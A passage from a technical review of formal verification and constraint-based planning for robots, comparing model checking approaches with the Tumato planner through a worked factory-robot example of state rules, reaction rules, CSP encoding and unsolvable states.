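| 1 | 1,799 | 90 s | 1.7 s |
| 2 | 22,572 | 1 h 45 min | 3 min 45 s |
| 3 | 45,743 | 6 h 57 min | 24 min |

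The largest case has about 25 times as many states as the smallest and takes almost 290 times as long. The translator takes up most of this time because it has to list the states before NuSMV can start. The drone model in Dinh and Holvoet's benchmark had almost five times as many states as the largest case here, yet NuSMV checked all four properties in about a second. The main reason is probably that NuSMV received that model as formulas and did not need a list of states. By listing the states first, the vGOAL translator gives up much of the advantage of a symbolic model checker.

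One of the two properties timed here is also rather weak. Yang and Holvoet check that the robots are safe in every execution, but for the deliveries they only check that *some* error-free execution completes them all. A system could pass this check even if its robots often ended up waiting for each other forever. The formula they print is weaker still, because it doesn't require the successful execution to be free of errors.

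Yang and Holvoet also propose a quicker search for errors. They first check each robot alone with its full list of deliveries, then all three robots together with only one delivery each, for all eight combinations of the two delivery types. These eleven checks took 25 minutes, compared with more than seven hours for the full check.

Yang and Holvoet prove that an error in any of the eleven checks means the specification is faulty, but they do not prove that the checks catch every fault. In the checks with three robots, the robots always begin at their starting positions and stop after one delivery each. These checks could miss a conflict that arises only when one robot is on its second delivery and another is still on its first.

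Another way to keep the model and the program consistent is to generate both from one description. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) does this for *behaviour trees*, a graphical notation for arranging a robot's actions. The developer writes the tree and its required properties in a dedicated language. The tool translates them for nuXmv and can also generate a Python or Haskell program from the same tree. Serbinowska and colleagues report deployments on several autonomous robots. This approach avoids translating an existing program by hand, but developers have to write their logic in the tool's language, and the proof applies to the robot only if the generated program matches the generated model.

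### Merging states and splitting them again

Developers can also shrink a model by merging states. The factory robot's battery variable already does this, because "ok" and "low" each stand for many charge levels. Merging causes false alarms when a property depends on differences between the merged states. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* starts with large groups of states and splits a group only when it causes a false alarm.

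Suppose the factory robot's battery holds 20 units, and each trip between the corridor and another location uses one unit. The battery counts as low when it has fewer than four units. When the battery is low, the robot goes to the charger, through the corridor if necessary, and recharges fully. Otherwise it keeps travelling between the workstations. The robot can start at any location with at least four units of charge. The developer wants to know whether the battery can ever run out.

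An exact model has 4 locations and 21 charge levels, or 84 states. The first abstraction has three groups of charge levels: 0, 1–3 and 4–20. It includes a step between groups if that step is possible from at least one level in the starting group. A trip that starts with 1–3 units may therefore end with 0, because a robot with one unit would use it up.

| Round | Groups of charge levels | Counterexample | Actual charge on this route |
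|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1–3, 4–20 | corridor (4–20), workstation (1–3), corridor (0) | 4, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1–2, 3, 4–20 | corridor (4–20), workstation (3), corridor (1–2), charger (0) | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4–20 | none | – |

In the first round, the tool checks the counterexample against the exact model and finds that the robot would still have two units when it returns to the corridor, so the alarm is false. It arose because the group 1–3 contains both level 3, at which the robot actually arrives at the workstation, and level 1, from which it could run empty. The tool separates these two levels and tries again. After another false alarm and another split, it finds no counterexample, so the battery never runs empty.

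The final abstraction has 20 states, compared with 84 in the exact model. With a 1,000-unit battery, the exact model would have 4,004 states and the abstraction would still have 20. The method also identifies real errors. If the battery counted as low only below three units, a robot could leave the corridor with three units and arrive at the charger with none. This counterexample would also occur in the exact model, so the tool would report it instead of splitting a group.

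Some properties cannot be proved from grouped battery levels alone. Suppose the developer wants to prove that the robot eventually returns to the charger. A trip that starts with 4–20 units may also end with 4–20 units, so the abstract model allows the robot to travel forever without its battery getting low. Such a loop remains as long as any group contains two of these levels, so removing it means giving every level its own group, which brings back the exact model. The developer can instead assume that a travelling robot's battery eventually becomes low. This keeps the abstraction small, but the proof then depends on one more assumption.

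### Model checking on the robot

In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) avoid a large model by representing only what the robot currently senses around it. Their small wheeled robot carries a laser scanner that measures its surroundings about five times a second and a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer with 1 GB of memory. When an obstacle appears ahead, the robot builds a model whose 15 states represent positions it could reach through short sequences of 90-degree turns and straight stretches.

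The robot then uses a counterexample as a plan. It gives the model checker the claim that no safe route leads to a position from which the way ahead is clear. In LTL, with the operator U for "until", the claim is:

not (safe U (safe and clear ahead))

If the claim is false, the counterexample is a safe route, and the robot follows it.

Chandler and colleagues wrote their own model checker for this because standard tools take too long to start. In an earlier project with a simulated car, SPIN needed about 20 milliseconds for verification, but compiling the model and exchanging data took about three seconds. The new program needed at most 21.62 milliseconds per plan, below the researchers' limit of 100 milliseconds. The model checker itself used less than 400 bytes of memory.

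Chandler and colleagues compared the robot with a simpler version that reacts to one obstacle at a time. In a cul-de-sac, each version made 45 runs from three starting positions. The planning robot took shorter paths on the whole and never collided, while the reactive one collided three times. Both versions also drove around an enclosed "playground" for five minutes, twice each. The reactive robot collided six times in total and spent more than a minute stuck in the cul-de-sac in each run. The planning robot had no collisions, but it once needed three plans in a row to get away from the cul-de-sac, so they concede that it might get trapped elsewhere. They did not test it against any other method that plans several steps ahead.

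The robot can plan this quickly because its model leaves out nearly all of the uncertainty that made the other checks computationally demanding. Chandler and colleagues assume that nothing around the robot moves, that sensor noise stays within known bounds, and that the robot turns accurately enough. The model also treats a path as endless if it is clear as far as the robot looks. A plan is therefore safe only for the surroundings as the robot sensed them, and a person who steps into the path can make it unsafe. The method does not verify a complete policy, because it finds one route for one situation. The robot also has no destination. An attempt to add one failed because the robot could not track its position precisely enough.

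### Unfaithful models and false assumptions

When Vermaelen and Holvoet say that model checking is often impractical, they may mean that nobody can write a faithful model of the environment. AJPF's use of random perceptions largely avoids this problem for properties of the robot's decisions, because the developer needs a complete list of possible inputs but not a model of how the environment produces them. Dennis and colleagues compiled their list by hand and would like to automate the work to avoid overlooking an input.

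The objection is stronger for properties of the outside world. AJPF needs no model of a satellite's orbit to show that the satellite eventually *believes* it is in position, but showing that it *is* in position requires modelling its engines and sensors or making assumptions about them.

The claim may also mean that the assumptions behind a proof are likely to fail, and the case studies mostly support it in this sense. One of the satellite proofs assumes that a satellite executing a plan always comes to believe it has reached its position. Dennis and colleagues doubt that anyone could ever guarantee this, and suggest adding probabilities to the analysis. The formula does include the assumption, though, so a reader can question it.

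Restrictions on the inputs are easier to miss. The theorem about a satellite that recovers from a broken thruster holds only if the other two thrusters keep working. This condition appears only in the list of inputs the researchers allowed, not in the formula, so an engineer given the theorem without that list might rely on it for a satellite with two broken thrusters.

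## Writing the specification for a constraint-based planner

An engineer who uses Tumato describes the robot in a text file instead of writing its decision logic. The file lists the state variables, resources, actions, safety rules and goals, and ends with a limit on plan length. A Tumato policy takes no account of anything the engineer left out of this file, just as the satellite theorem covered only the inputs on its permitted list.

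### From one outcome per action to several

*Sound and complete reactive UAV behavior using constraint programming* (Tung Dinh, Cruz Torres and Holvoet, 2018) introduced the planner for drones. (Tung Dinh is the Dinh of the drone benchmark.) The programme for the 2018 ICAPS workshop *Planning and Robotics* lists five-minute talks on this paper and on the same researchers' work combining planning with model checking.

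The original planner assumed a deterministic environment, in which every action has exactly one outcome. Vermaelen mentions preliminary experiments in which the planner coped with some uncertainty. This is plausible, because its policies had an entry for every state, so a robot that ended up in an unexpected state could continue from there. But the planner could not check beforehand whether that state was safe. Engineers expressed safety through *reaction rules*, which require or forbid an action in given states.

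In 2023, Vermaelen and Holvoet extended the language. An action can now have a cost or duration, as well as *alternative effects*, which are outcomes other than the intended one. They also introduced *state rules*, which are conditions that must hold in every listed next state. A 2024 journal article presented the extended planner as Tumato 2.0. The language still includes reaction rules.

### Variables, resources and actions

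The file begins with the state vector. Each variable takes one line, such as `state S_Load can be loaded, free`, and the factory robot needs four of these lines.

The next part of the specification covers the resources, which for this robot are its motors and its conveyor. Two actions that control the same resource cannot run at the same time. Receiving a workpiece controls both resources, because the motors have to hold the robot in place during the transfer. Stopping the conveyor leaves the motors free, so the resource constraints alone would allow the robot to drive while it stops the conveyor.

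The engineer then describes each action. Its *preconditions* must hold before the robot can execute it, and its *nominal effects* are the intended outcome. The published specification contains these eight:

| Action | Duration | Resources | Preconditions | Nominal effects | Alternative effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to workstation 1 | 10 | motors | in corridor | at workstation 1 | in corridor |
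| Move to workstation 2 | 10 | motors | in corridor | at workstation 2 | none |
| Move to charger | 10 | motors | in corridor | at charger | none |
| Move to corridor | 2 | motors | not in corridor | in corridor | none |
| Receive workpiece | 3 | motors, conveyor | at workstation 1, free | conveyor on, loaded | conveyor on, free; *or* conveyor off, free |
| Deliver workpiece | 3 | motors, conveyor | at workstation 2, loaded | conveyor on, free | conveyor on, loaded |
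| Stop conveyor | 1 | conveyor | conveyor on | conveyor off | none |
| Charge | 50 | motors | at charger | battery ok | none |

The durations are relative, and the planner uses them only to choose between ways of restoring safety after something has gone wrong. An action without a stated duration defaults to 0.

The two alternative effects of receiving a workpiece are the stuck workpiece and the blocked belt described earlier. A variable that an effect does not mention keeps its value. Suppose the robot is at workstation 1 with a charged battery, no load and the conveyor off, and a heavy workpiece blocks the belt. The robot's state then does not change. The policy therefore keeps selecting the same action for as long as the belt is blocked, because no other action can load the robot. An engineer who wants the robot to call for help instead has to include the blockage in the state vector,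 for example by giving the conveyor variable a third value, "blocked". This raises the number of states from 32 to 48.

No action in the table drains the battery, so in the planner's model a charged battery stays charged forever. The real battery will run down, and the policy handles this correctly because it has entries for the low-battery states. But because the model omits the drain, the planner cannot guarantee any safety rule that depends on the battery.

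### Why only nominal effects count towards goals

Tumato uses the two kinds of effect differently. When it plans towards a goal, it assumes that every action has its nominal effect. When it checks safety, it considers all the effects in the list. With state rules, an action *a* is allowed in a state *s* under this condition:

allowed(a, s) ⇔ every nominal or alternative effect of a in s leads to a state that satisfies all state rules

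A delivery plan therefore assumes that the workpiece won't get stuck. If it does, the robot is in a different state, and the policy has an entry for that state too.

Vermaelen and Holvoet contrast this with the textbook *Automated Planning and Acting*, whose approach lets a planner use any possible outcome to reach a goal. They do not want a robot to rely on an accident, so the engineer has to decide which outcome is the intended one. If the engineer listed the stuck workpiece as the nominal effect and successful loading as an alternative, Tumato would find no way to load the robot and would return no policy.

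Some actions, such as a coin toss, have no intended outcome. Vermaelen and Holvoet suggest modelling the toss as two actions, one with heads as its nominal effect and tails as its alternative, and the other with the reverse. The planner can then plan for either side, but the policy must be safe whichever side comes up.

This division into nominal and alternative effects replaces probabilities. Vermaelen and Holvoet consider unintended outcomes too sporadic for accurate estimates. In their 2025 paper on the language, they add that such estimates would also be hard to keep reliable as the environment changes. They don't think of outcomes as fully nondeterministic either, since a normal trip usually succeeds. Labelling one outcome as nominal records that it is the usual one without assigning it a probability.

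The engineer still has to know which outcomes are possible. Vermaelen and Holvoet expect to learn this from experts or from running the robot for an extended period. An outcome too rare for anyone to estimate its probability may also be too rare to occur in that period, so leaving out probabilities solves only part of the problem.

### The conveyor rules, written both ways

The conveyor must never run while the robot is in the corridor or at the charger. To enforce this with reaction rules, the engineer has to work out which actions could cause it. Vermaelen and Holvoet list three rules:

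- If the robot is in the corridor or at the charger and the conveyor is on, stop the conveyor.
- If the robot is in the corridor or at the charger and the conveyor is off, do not receive or deliver a workpiece.
- If the conveyor is on, do not move to the corridor, the charger or workstation 1.

Workstation 1 appears in the last rule because a failed trip there leaves the robot in the corridor. Actions could not fail in the original planner, so the engineer had to think of this case without help from the model. Vermaelen and Holvoet seem unsure whether their list is complete, since a comment below it reads "And probably more rules".

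A single state rule replaces the list:

(Location = corridor or Location = charger) → Conveyor = off

The planner now works out the consequences from each action's effects. The table compares the results for states where the conveyor is running.

| Location | Action | Possible next states | State rule | Reaction rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either workstation | Move to corridor | corridor, on | forbids | forbid |
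| Corridor | Move to workstation 1 | workstation 1, on; corridor, on | forbids | forbid |
| Corridor | Move to workstation 2 | workstation 2, on | permits | permit, but only while also stopping the conveyor |
| Corridor | Move to charger | charger, on | forbids | forbid |
| Charger | Move to corridor | corridor, on | forbids | forbid |
| Charger | Charge | charger, on | forbids | permit, but only while also stopping the conveyor |
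| Corridor or charger | Stop conveyor | same location, off | permits | require |

Receiving and delivering are missing from this table because their preconditions already restrict them to the workstations. The reaction rule that forbids them elsewhere is therefore redundant, although it would matter if someone relaxed the preconditions.

The state rule is stricter about charging than the reaction rules are. When a robot executes several actions at once, Tumato allows for any of them to take effect first. If the robot charged while stopping the belt, the battery could therefore be full before the belt had stopped. This is unrealistic, since charging has a duration of 50 and stopping the belt has a duration of 1, but the planner does not consider durations when it determines the possible next states. The same caution makes more sense at a workstation. A robot that started driving while its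 belt was slowing down might reach the corridor before the belt stopped, so the state rule requires it to stop the belt before it leaves.

The state rule is more lenient in the corridor. Suppose an outside disturbance has left the robot there with its conveyor belt running. The robot could satisfy the rule by driving to workstation 2, where the belt is allowed to run, but it would have to cross the corridor with the belt on. The planner avoids this only because stopping the belt takes 1 unit of time and the trip takes 10. If the engineer had omitted the durations, both actions would count as 0, and the planner could choose either.

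Vermaelen and Holvoet discuss this situation for a robot with a low battery, but they say that driving to the *charger* would also restore safety. This contradicts their rule, which requires the belt to be off at the charger as well.

Vermaelen and Holvoet's 2025 paper translates reaction rules and state rules into LTL. A reaction rule becomes G(condition → action), or G(condition → not action) if it forbids the action. A state rule with the condition *b* becomes G(X(b)), which means that *b* holds after every step. A model checker accepts an LTL formula only if it holds in every execution of the model, so G(X(b)) covers the alternative effects as long as the model contains them. Vermaelen and Holvoet argue that LTL falls short here because it cannot reason about different possible futures, but this check does not require that ability.

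Reaction rules are still useful alongside state rules because some requirements concern the action itself. For example, the inspection drone must notify its operator when the battery is low. A state rule could express this only with an extra variable that records whether the drone has sent the notification.

### An order of magnitude fewer rules?

Vermaelen and Holvoet conclude that their approach requires "an order of magnitude fewer rules" and is therefore less prone to errors. The reduction is smaller in the factory robot example, where, as printed, one state rule replaces three reaction rules. If each reaction rule could name only one action, there would be six reaction rules, two of them superfluous.

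A larger factory could need ten single-action rules in place of one state rule. Each additional workstation that the robot might fail to reach adds one forbidden trip, so five such workstations would bring the total to ten. If only one action can cause a hazard, a state rule does not reduce the number of rules. The ratio of single-action rules to state rules depends on the robot and on how the rules are counted, and the paper reports no counts for its larger test model.

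The better argument for state rules is that the engineer does not have to revise them when the actions change. This advantage would remain even if the numbers of rules were equal. The group's later study with participants does not show whether engineers make fewer mistakes with state rules, because it compares Tumato with ad hoc programs and not one kind of rule with the other. The shorter specification does not reduce the solver's work. Vermaelen and Holvoet report slightly more constraints with the state rule than with reaction rules.

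### Goals and plan length

The factory robot has three goals, and their order determines their priority:

1. When the battery is low, the goal is a charged battery.
2. When the robot is loaded, the goal is to be free.
3. When the robot is free, the goal is to be loaded.

Each goal is active only while its condition holds. Since a robot is always either loaded or free, the last two goals alternate and keep it working. The battery goal takes precedence over both, so a loaded robot with a low battery carries its workpiece to the charger before delivering it. To make the robot deliver its workpiece first and recharge once it is free, an engineer can put the battery goal second, after the delivery goal. If the battery goal came last, it would never become active, because one of the transport goals always is. Tumato also accepts goals without conditions and goals that the robot must achieve together.

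It is easy to make mistakes when translating priorities into logic. The general formula that Vermaelen and Holvoet print in 2025 would give this requirement for the delivery goal:

G((Battery = ok and Load = loaded) → ((Battery = ok and Load = loaded) U (Load = free)))

This formula requires the battery to stay charged until the robot has delivered its workpiece. If the battery runs low on the way, the formula is false even if the robot correctly goes to the charger. The formula needs "or Battery = low" after "Load = free". Vermaelen and Holvoet include this exception in the paper's later case study of a similar robot.

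The last entry in the file is the maximum plan length, which limits how many steps ahead the planner looks. It keeps the computation manageable and has no effect on how long the robot can operate. For the factory robot, the limit is 5. After a successful pick-up, the robot needs four steps to reach its goal: stop the conveyor, move to the corridor, move to workstation 2 and deliver. With a limit of 3, Tumato would report this normal state as unsolvable, and the engineer might waste time looking for a mistake in the safety rules.

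### Mistakes in the specification and how they show up

The planner gives no warning when an alternative effect is missing. Vermaelen and Holvoet describe a robot on a 5 × 5 grid whose outer cells are dangerous, perhaps because they lie next to stairs. A move to the right may also take the robot into a neighbouring row. The planner forbids moves to the right that could end in an outer cell through this deviation only if the engineer has listed it. Otherwise, the mistake may become apparent only when the robot reaches the stairs.

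Adding a realistic effect can also leave Tumato unable to produce a policy. The published specification assumes that stopping the conveyor never fails. Suppose an engineer adds the alternative effect that the belt keeps running. In the corridor, trying to stop the belt might now leave the robot in an unsafe state, so the state rule forbids it and allows only driving to workstation 2 with the belt on. At the charger, the rule allows no action while the belt is running, so Tumato reports the four states where this happens and returns no policy.

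Reaction rules would work better in this case. They require the robot to try to stop the belt but not to succeed, so it can try again if the first attempt fails.

Another mistake is to add an action without updating the reaction rules. For example, the engineer might give the factory robot a new action, "clear belt", which runs the conveyor to throw off a stuck workpiece. It has no preconditions, and its effects are "conveyor on" and "free". The existing reaction rules forbid receiving and delivering in the corridor, but not clearing the belt. A loaded robot in the corridor has the goal of being free, and clearing the belt achieves this in one step. Tumato could therefore generate a policy that obeys every rule in the file but makes the robot throw workpieces onto the corridor floor.

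The state rule already prevents this, because clearing the belt would leave the conveyor running in the corridor. But it does not prevent the robot from clearing its belt at workstation 1, right after loading. The robot could then pick up and throw off workpieces forever, fulfilling both transport goals in turn without delivering anything. This is possible because the goal requires the robot to be free but does not require it to have delivered its workpiece. This made no difference in the original specification, because the robot could become free only by delivering.

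Finally, the engineer may have to exclude some states by assumption. In the grid example, many cells allow no safe move. Tumato requires a solution for every valid state, so it returns no policy until the engineer declares that the robot will never be in those cells. The planner lists the states it could not solve, but deciding whether they are really impossible is harder than finding them.

If the engineer of the factory robot adds a second state rule, that the battery must not be low at a workstation, so that a robot with an empty battery never blocks one, Tumato would report the four states in which the robot is at a workstation with a low battery and a running belt. Stopping the belt leaves the robot at the workstation with a low battery, which violates the new rule, and leaving at once puts the robot in the corridor with the belt running, which violates the old one. The engineer could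 get a policy by excluding these states, but the robot would enter one of them if its battery ran low during loading, and the policy would have no entry for that state. The robot could solve the problem in two steps, by stopping the belt and then leaving, but the state rules require a safe state after one step.

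## How the solver turns the specification into a policy

Tumato translates the specification into constraint satisfaction problems (CSPs). A CSP consists of variables, a finite *domain* of possible values for each variable, and conditions on those values, called constraints. A solution gives every variable one value from its domain so that all the constraints hold. In a sudoku, for example, the variables are the empty squares, the domains contain the digits 1 to 9, and the constraints forbid repeating a digit in a row, column or block.

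Tumato, rather than the engineer, generates these constraints and passes them to Choco-solver, a Java library for constraint programming. But Vermaelen and Holvoet try to keep the planner independent of any particular solver.

### A plan written as constraints

The solution to each CSP is a plan, a short sequence of steps that takes the robot from a given state to the active goal. Suppose the plan has N steps, where N is at most the maximum plan length. For every time t from 0 to N, the CSP has the variables Location(t), Battery(t), Load(t) and Conveyor(t), which together make up the state s(t). It also has a yes-or-no variable exec(a, t) for every action a and every time t before N, which records whether the robot executes a between t and t + 1. A five-step plan for the factory robot therefore involves 24 state variables and 40 yes-or-no variables.

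Vermaelen and Holvoet describe the constraints mostly in words in 2023, and their 2025 paper gives LTL versions of many of them. For a single plan, they can be written like this:

| Constraint | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | s(0) is the given state | Location(0) = workstation 1 |
| Precondition | exec(a, t) → precondition of a holds in s(t) | exec(deliver, t) → (Location(t) = workstation 2 and Load(t) = loaded) |
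| Resources | not (exec(a, t) and exec(b, t)), if a and b share a resource | not (exec(deliver, t) and exec(stop conveyor, t)) |
| Nominal effects | exec(a, t) → nominal effects of a hold in s(t + 1) | exec(deliver, t) → (Load(t + 1) = free and Conveyor(t + 1) = on) |
| Unchanged variables | v(t + 1) ≠ v(t) → exec(a, t) for some action a that sets v | Battery(t + 1) ≠ Battery(t) → exec(charge, t) |
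| Reaction rule | condition holds in s(t) → exec(a, t), or → not exec(a, t) | Conveyor(t) = on → not exec(move to corridor, t) |
| State rule | exec(a, t) → the rule holds after every listed effect of a in s(t) | exec(move to workstation 1, t) → Conveyor(t) = off |
| Goal | goal holds in s(N) | Load(N) = free |

The constraint on unchanged variables is easy to forget, but without it the solver could count a workpiece as delivered by changing Load from "loaded" to "free" while the robot does nothing. Planning researchers call this the *frame problem*.

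The factory robot's eight actions form 28 pairs, and the resource constraints rule out 23 of them because both actions need the same resource, either the motors or the conveyor. The other five pairs combine stopping the conveyor with one of the four trips or with charging, so the robot never executes more than two actions at once.

A state rule produces one constraint for each outcome of each action. The eight actions have twelve listed outcomes in total, so the conveyor rule adds twelve constraints per step. Eight of these always hold, because the outcome leaves the robot at a workstation or with its belt off. The other four require the belt to be off before the robot charges, moves to the corridor or the charger, or attempts the trip to workstation 1, which may fail.

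These constraints apply only if the robot acts, so a robot in the corridor with its belt running could satisfy them all by doing nothing. The rule must therefore also hold in s(t + 1) when no action changes the state. This requirement lets a state rule *force* the robot to act, as Vermaelen and Holvoet say it does.

Tumato's own encoding is larger than this one. It starts with more than 800 variables for the factory robot, many of which presumably represent possible next states.

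### Propagation and search

The solver uses the constraints to remove values that cannot be part of any solution, because trying every combination of values would take far too long. This is called *propagation*, and each removal may allow others.

Suppose the factory robot is at workstation 1 with a charged battery, a workpiece on board and the belt off. Its active goal is to be free, and the solver is looking for a three-step plan. The robot can deliver only at workstation 2, so it cannot deliver in the first step. From workstation 1 it can move only to the corridor, so it cannot deliver in the second step either. It must therefore deliver in the third step, which means it must be at workstation 2 at time 2. It can get there only from the corridor, so it must be in the corridor at time 1.

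| Variable | Initial domain | After reasoning forwards from the start | After reasoning backwards from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location(1) | all four locations | workstation 1, corridor | corridor |
| Location(2) | all four locations | all four locations | workstation 2 |
| Load(1) | loaded, free | loaded | loaded |
| Load(2) | loaded, free | loaded | loaded |

Propagation alone has found the plan: move to the corridor, move to workstation 2, deliver.

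With four steps, several plans are possible, and propagation stops before every variable has a single value. The solver then has to *search*. It picks a variable, tries one of its remaining values and propagates again. For example, it might try Location(2) = workstation 1, meaning the robot turned back or never left. The robot could then be no further than the corridor at time 3, so it could not deliver by time 4, and Load(4) would have no value left. The solver therefore goes back, removes workstation 1 from the domain of Location(2), and tries another value.

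If every attempt ends this way, no plan of that length exists. A complete search like this can show that a problem has no solution, which matters when Tumato reports that it cannot solve a state.

### One problem for every state

Tumato sets up one CSP for each valid starting state, which makes 32 for the factory robot. It solves them all before the robot starts work and stores only the first step of each plan in the policy. In the example above, the entry for the starting state is "move to corridor". Once the robot reaches the corridor, it looks up the entry for its new state, which comes from a different CSP.

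The later steps still have to obey the rules. Otherwise, a plan could start with a permitted action and then rely on a forbidden one, such as entering the corridor with the belt running. The stored first step might then lead to a state where the robot could not safely reach its goal.

Solving each state separately also makes alternative effects easier to handle. The planner checks that each alternative outcome is safe but does not have to plan beyond it, because the resulting state has its own CSP. Each additional alternative effect therefore adds one constraint per state rule and step, whereas an explicit-state model checker would have to explore another branch.

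State explosion is still a problem because Tumato must solve one CSP for each valid state. If every state of Dinh and Holvoet's inspection drone were valid, it would have to solve 221,184 CSPs. NuSMV represents many states with one formula, but Tumato, as Vermaelen and Holvoet describe it, handles them one by one. The planner thus avoids much of the work that nondeterminism causes, but additional state variables still add work.

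### Plans that undo each other

Storing only first steps creates a new problem, because two plans can each reach the goal while their first steps cancel out. Suppose the factory robot has a charged battery, no load and its belt off. Its goal is to obtain a workpiece, and the maximum plan length is 5. The solver could return these two plans:

| Starting location | Plan | Policy entry |
|---|---|---|
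| Workstation 2 | corridor, workstation 1, receive | move to corridor |
| Corridor | workstation 2, corridor, workstation 1, receive | move to workstation 2 |

Both plans obey every rule and reach the goal within five steps. But a robot that follows the two policy entries drives back and forth between the corridor and workstation 2 forever. The plan from the corridor would take the robot to workstation 1 on its second visit to the corridor, but the policy has no memory, so the robot takes the same action there every time.

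Vermaelen and Holvoet mention the remedy only in a parenthesis, where they write that constraints "are added automatically" to obtain plans that do not conflict, as in the original planner by Tung Dinh and colleagues. Their 2023 paper does not specify these constraints. In their 2025 paper, the intended result is that the nominal effect of each state's action brings the robot closer to the goal, according to "some distance metric". This would exclude the loop, but the paper does not identify the metric or the constraints that enforce this progress.

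A planner could get this result by always choosing the shortest plan. Let d(s) be the number of steps in the shortest plan from state s. If the robot takes the first step of that plan and it succeeds, the new state s′ satisfies

d(s′) = d(s) − 1

In the example, d = 3 at workstation 2, d = 2 in the corridor, and d = 1 at workstation 1. The planner would reject the four-step plan from the corridor because a two-step plan exists. The robot could then return to an earlier state only if an action failed or something disturbed it.

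Tumato may well try short plans first and lengthen them if necessary. The engineer sets only an upper limit on plan length, and neither paper explains how the planner chooses a length below it. But the numbers of variables and constraints both grow about tenfold while Tumato solves the factory example, which would fit this approach. Constraints that only excluded conflicting actions would not need so many new variables.

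Alternatively, the planner could fix the entries for all the states along a plan once the solver has found it, and require later plans to follow these entries. This also prevents loops, provided that no plan visits the same state twice. But a later plan might then have to follow a detour that makes it exceed the maximum length, so the planner could report a state as unsolvable only because of the order in which it solved the states.

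Using shortest plans does not prevent conflicts between goals. Suppose an engineer wants to keep workstation 2 clear and adds a top-priority goal that sends the robot to the charger whenever it is at workstation 2. A loaded robot in the corridor has the goal of delivering, so it drives to workstation 2. There the new goal becomes active, and the robot leaves without delivering. Back in the corridor, its goal is to deliver again, so it returns to workstation 2. The robot never delivers anything, even though both policy entries come from the shortest plan for the goal active at the time. Neither paper says whether Tumato's added constraints would detect this.

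### Two actions at once

The policy printed in 2023 tells a robot at workstation 2 with a charged battery, no load and a running belt to stop the conveyor. The robot's goal is to obtain a workpiece, and the preconditions allow only two actions: moving to the corridor and stopping the conveyor. These use different resources, so there are four possibilities:

| Actions | Possible next states | State rule |
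|---|---|---|
| None | workstation 2, belt on | satisfied |
| Move to corridor | corridor, belt on | violated |
| Stop conveyor | workstation 2, belt off | satisfied |
| Both | workstation 2, belt off; *or* corridor, belt on | violated in the second case |

Without the rule, the robot would start towards workstation 1 at once. Stopping the belt would be a wasted step, since the belt will have to run again when the robot picks up its next workpiece.

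For the last row, Tumato assumes that either driving to the corridor or stopping the belt could take effect first. The robot then looks up its new state, so every possible outcome of each action must be safe by itself. A simpler planner could combine the two effects into one next state, with the robot in the corridor and its belt off, which satisfies the rule. Vermaelen and Holvoet say that reaction rules would allow the robot to drive and stop the belt at the same time, but one of the reaction rules they list forbids any move to the corridor while the belt is running.

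Doing nothing also satisfies the state rule. Obtaining a workpiece takes four steps from here (stop the conveyor, move to the corridor, move to workstation 1, receive), so the robot could wait one step and stay within the limit of five. But a policy that waits here would wait forever, because waiting leads back to the same state. The planner has to exclude waiting for the same reason it has to exclude the loop between the corridor and workstation 2, which leaves stopping the conveyor as the only option.

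Considering each effect separately can also make the planner too permissive. Suppose the engineer had listed the conveyor, but not the motors, as a resource for receiving a workpiece. At workstation 1 with the belt off, the rules would allow the robot to receive a workpiece while moving to the corridor. Each effect is safe alone, because the belt may run at a workstation and the robot may enter the corridor with the belt off. But if both happen before the monitoring module next updates the state vector, the robot ends up in the corridor with its belt running.

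In a footnote, Vermaelen and Holvoet advise engineers to give a shared resource to actions that interfere with each other. The published specification does this for receiving and delivering. An engineer who thinks of resources only as hardware could easily overlook that the resource list is also part of the safety argument.

### Restoring safety at the lowest cost

Another printed entry covers a robot in the corridor with a low battery, no load and a running belt. This state already violates the state rule, so something outside the model must have put the robot there. The robot's next state must be safe, and its goal is to charge the battery.

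| Actions | Possible next states | Safe? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | corridor, belt on | no | – |
| Move to workstation 1 | workstation 1, belt on; *or* corridor, belt on | no | 10 |
| Move to charger | charger, belt on | no | 10 |
| Move to workstation 2 | workstation 2, belt on | yes | 10 |
| Stop conveyor | corridor, belt off | yes | 1 |
| Stop conveyor and move to workstation 2 | corridor, belt off; *or* workstation 2, belt on | yes | at least 10 |

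Stopping the conveyor while moving to workstation 1 or the charger is not safe either, because the trip might take effect first.

Three choices restore safety, and each can be part of a plan that charges the battery. After stopping the conveyor, the robot needs only two more steps. If it goes to workstation 2 with the belt running, it then has to stop the belt, return to the corridor, move to the charger and charge, for a total of five steps, just within the limit. The planner compares the durations and chooses to stop the conveyor. The 2023 paper does not say whether the planner adds up the durations of simultaneous actions or uses the longest, but the result here is the same.

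To make this choice, the solver has to minimise a cost. A common method is to find one solution and then add a constraint that the next must have a lower cost. If the solver first finds the trip to workstation 2, it looks for a solution with a duration below 10 and finds stopping the conveyor. It then looks for one below 1 and finds none, so stopping the conveyor is the minimum. Vermaelen and Holvoet leave out the details because these depend on the solver, but warn that this search slows the planner down as plans get longer or more states are unsafe.

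Choosing the quickest action in an unsafe state cannot bring back the loops, even if that action is not the first step of the shortest plan. The robot leaves the unsafe state after one step, and the state rules forbid every action that might lead back to an unsafe state, so only another disturbance could return it to one.

In safe states, the planner does not use durations, and Vermaelen writes that it considers all sets of actions that maintain safety equally valid. If the factory had a second charger that took ten times as long to reach, the planner might send a robot with a low battery to either one. An engineer therefore cannot use durations to make the planner prefer efficient actions.

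Vermaelen and Holvoet suggest using costs instead of durations for the numbers, or dealing with risk explicitly. This would make sense where the quickest response is not the safest, for example if stopping a belt abruptly could throw a heavy workpiece onto the floor.

### When no policy exists

If the solver finds no plan for a valid state, Tumato reports that state and returns no policy for any state. Vermaelen and Holvoet contrast this with LTL planners that look for the strategy with the fewest or least serious violations when they cannot satisfy every requirement. With Tumato, the engineer learns of the problem before the robot starts work, whereas a planner that computes new plans during operation might not fail until the robot is in that state.

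The report is less informative than a model checker's counterexample. It shows where planning failed, but not which rule caused the failure or whether the plan was merely too long. The engineer has to work that out from the specification.

Suppose workpieces get in the way at the charger, so the engineer adds a second state rule to the published specification:

Location = charger → Load = free

The maximum plan length is still 5. Seven states now have no solution, and all of them have a loaded robot:

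| Location | Battery | Conveyor | Steps in the shortest permitted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | low | off | 6 |
| Corridor | low | on | 6, or 7 if the robot stops the belt first |
| Workstation 1 | low | off | 7 |
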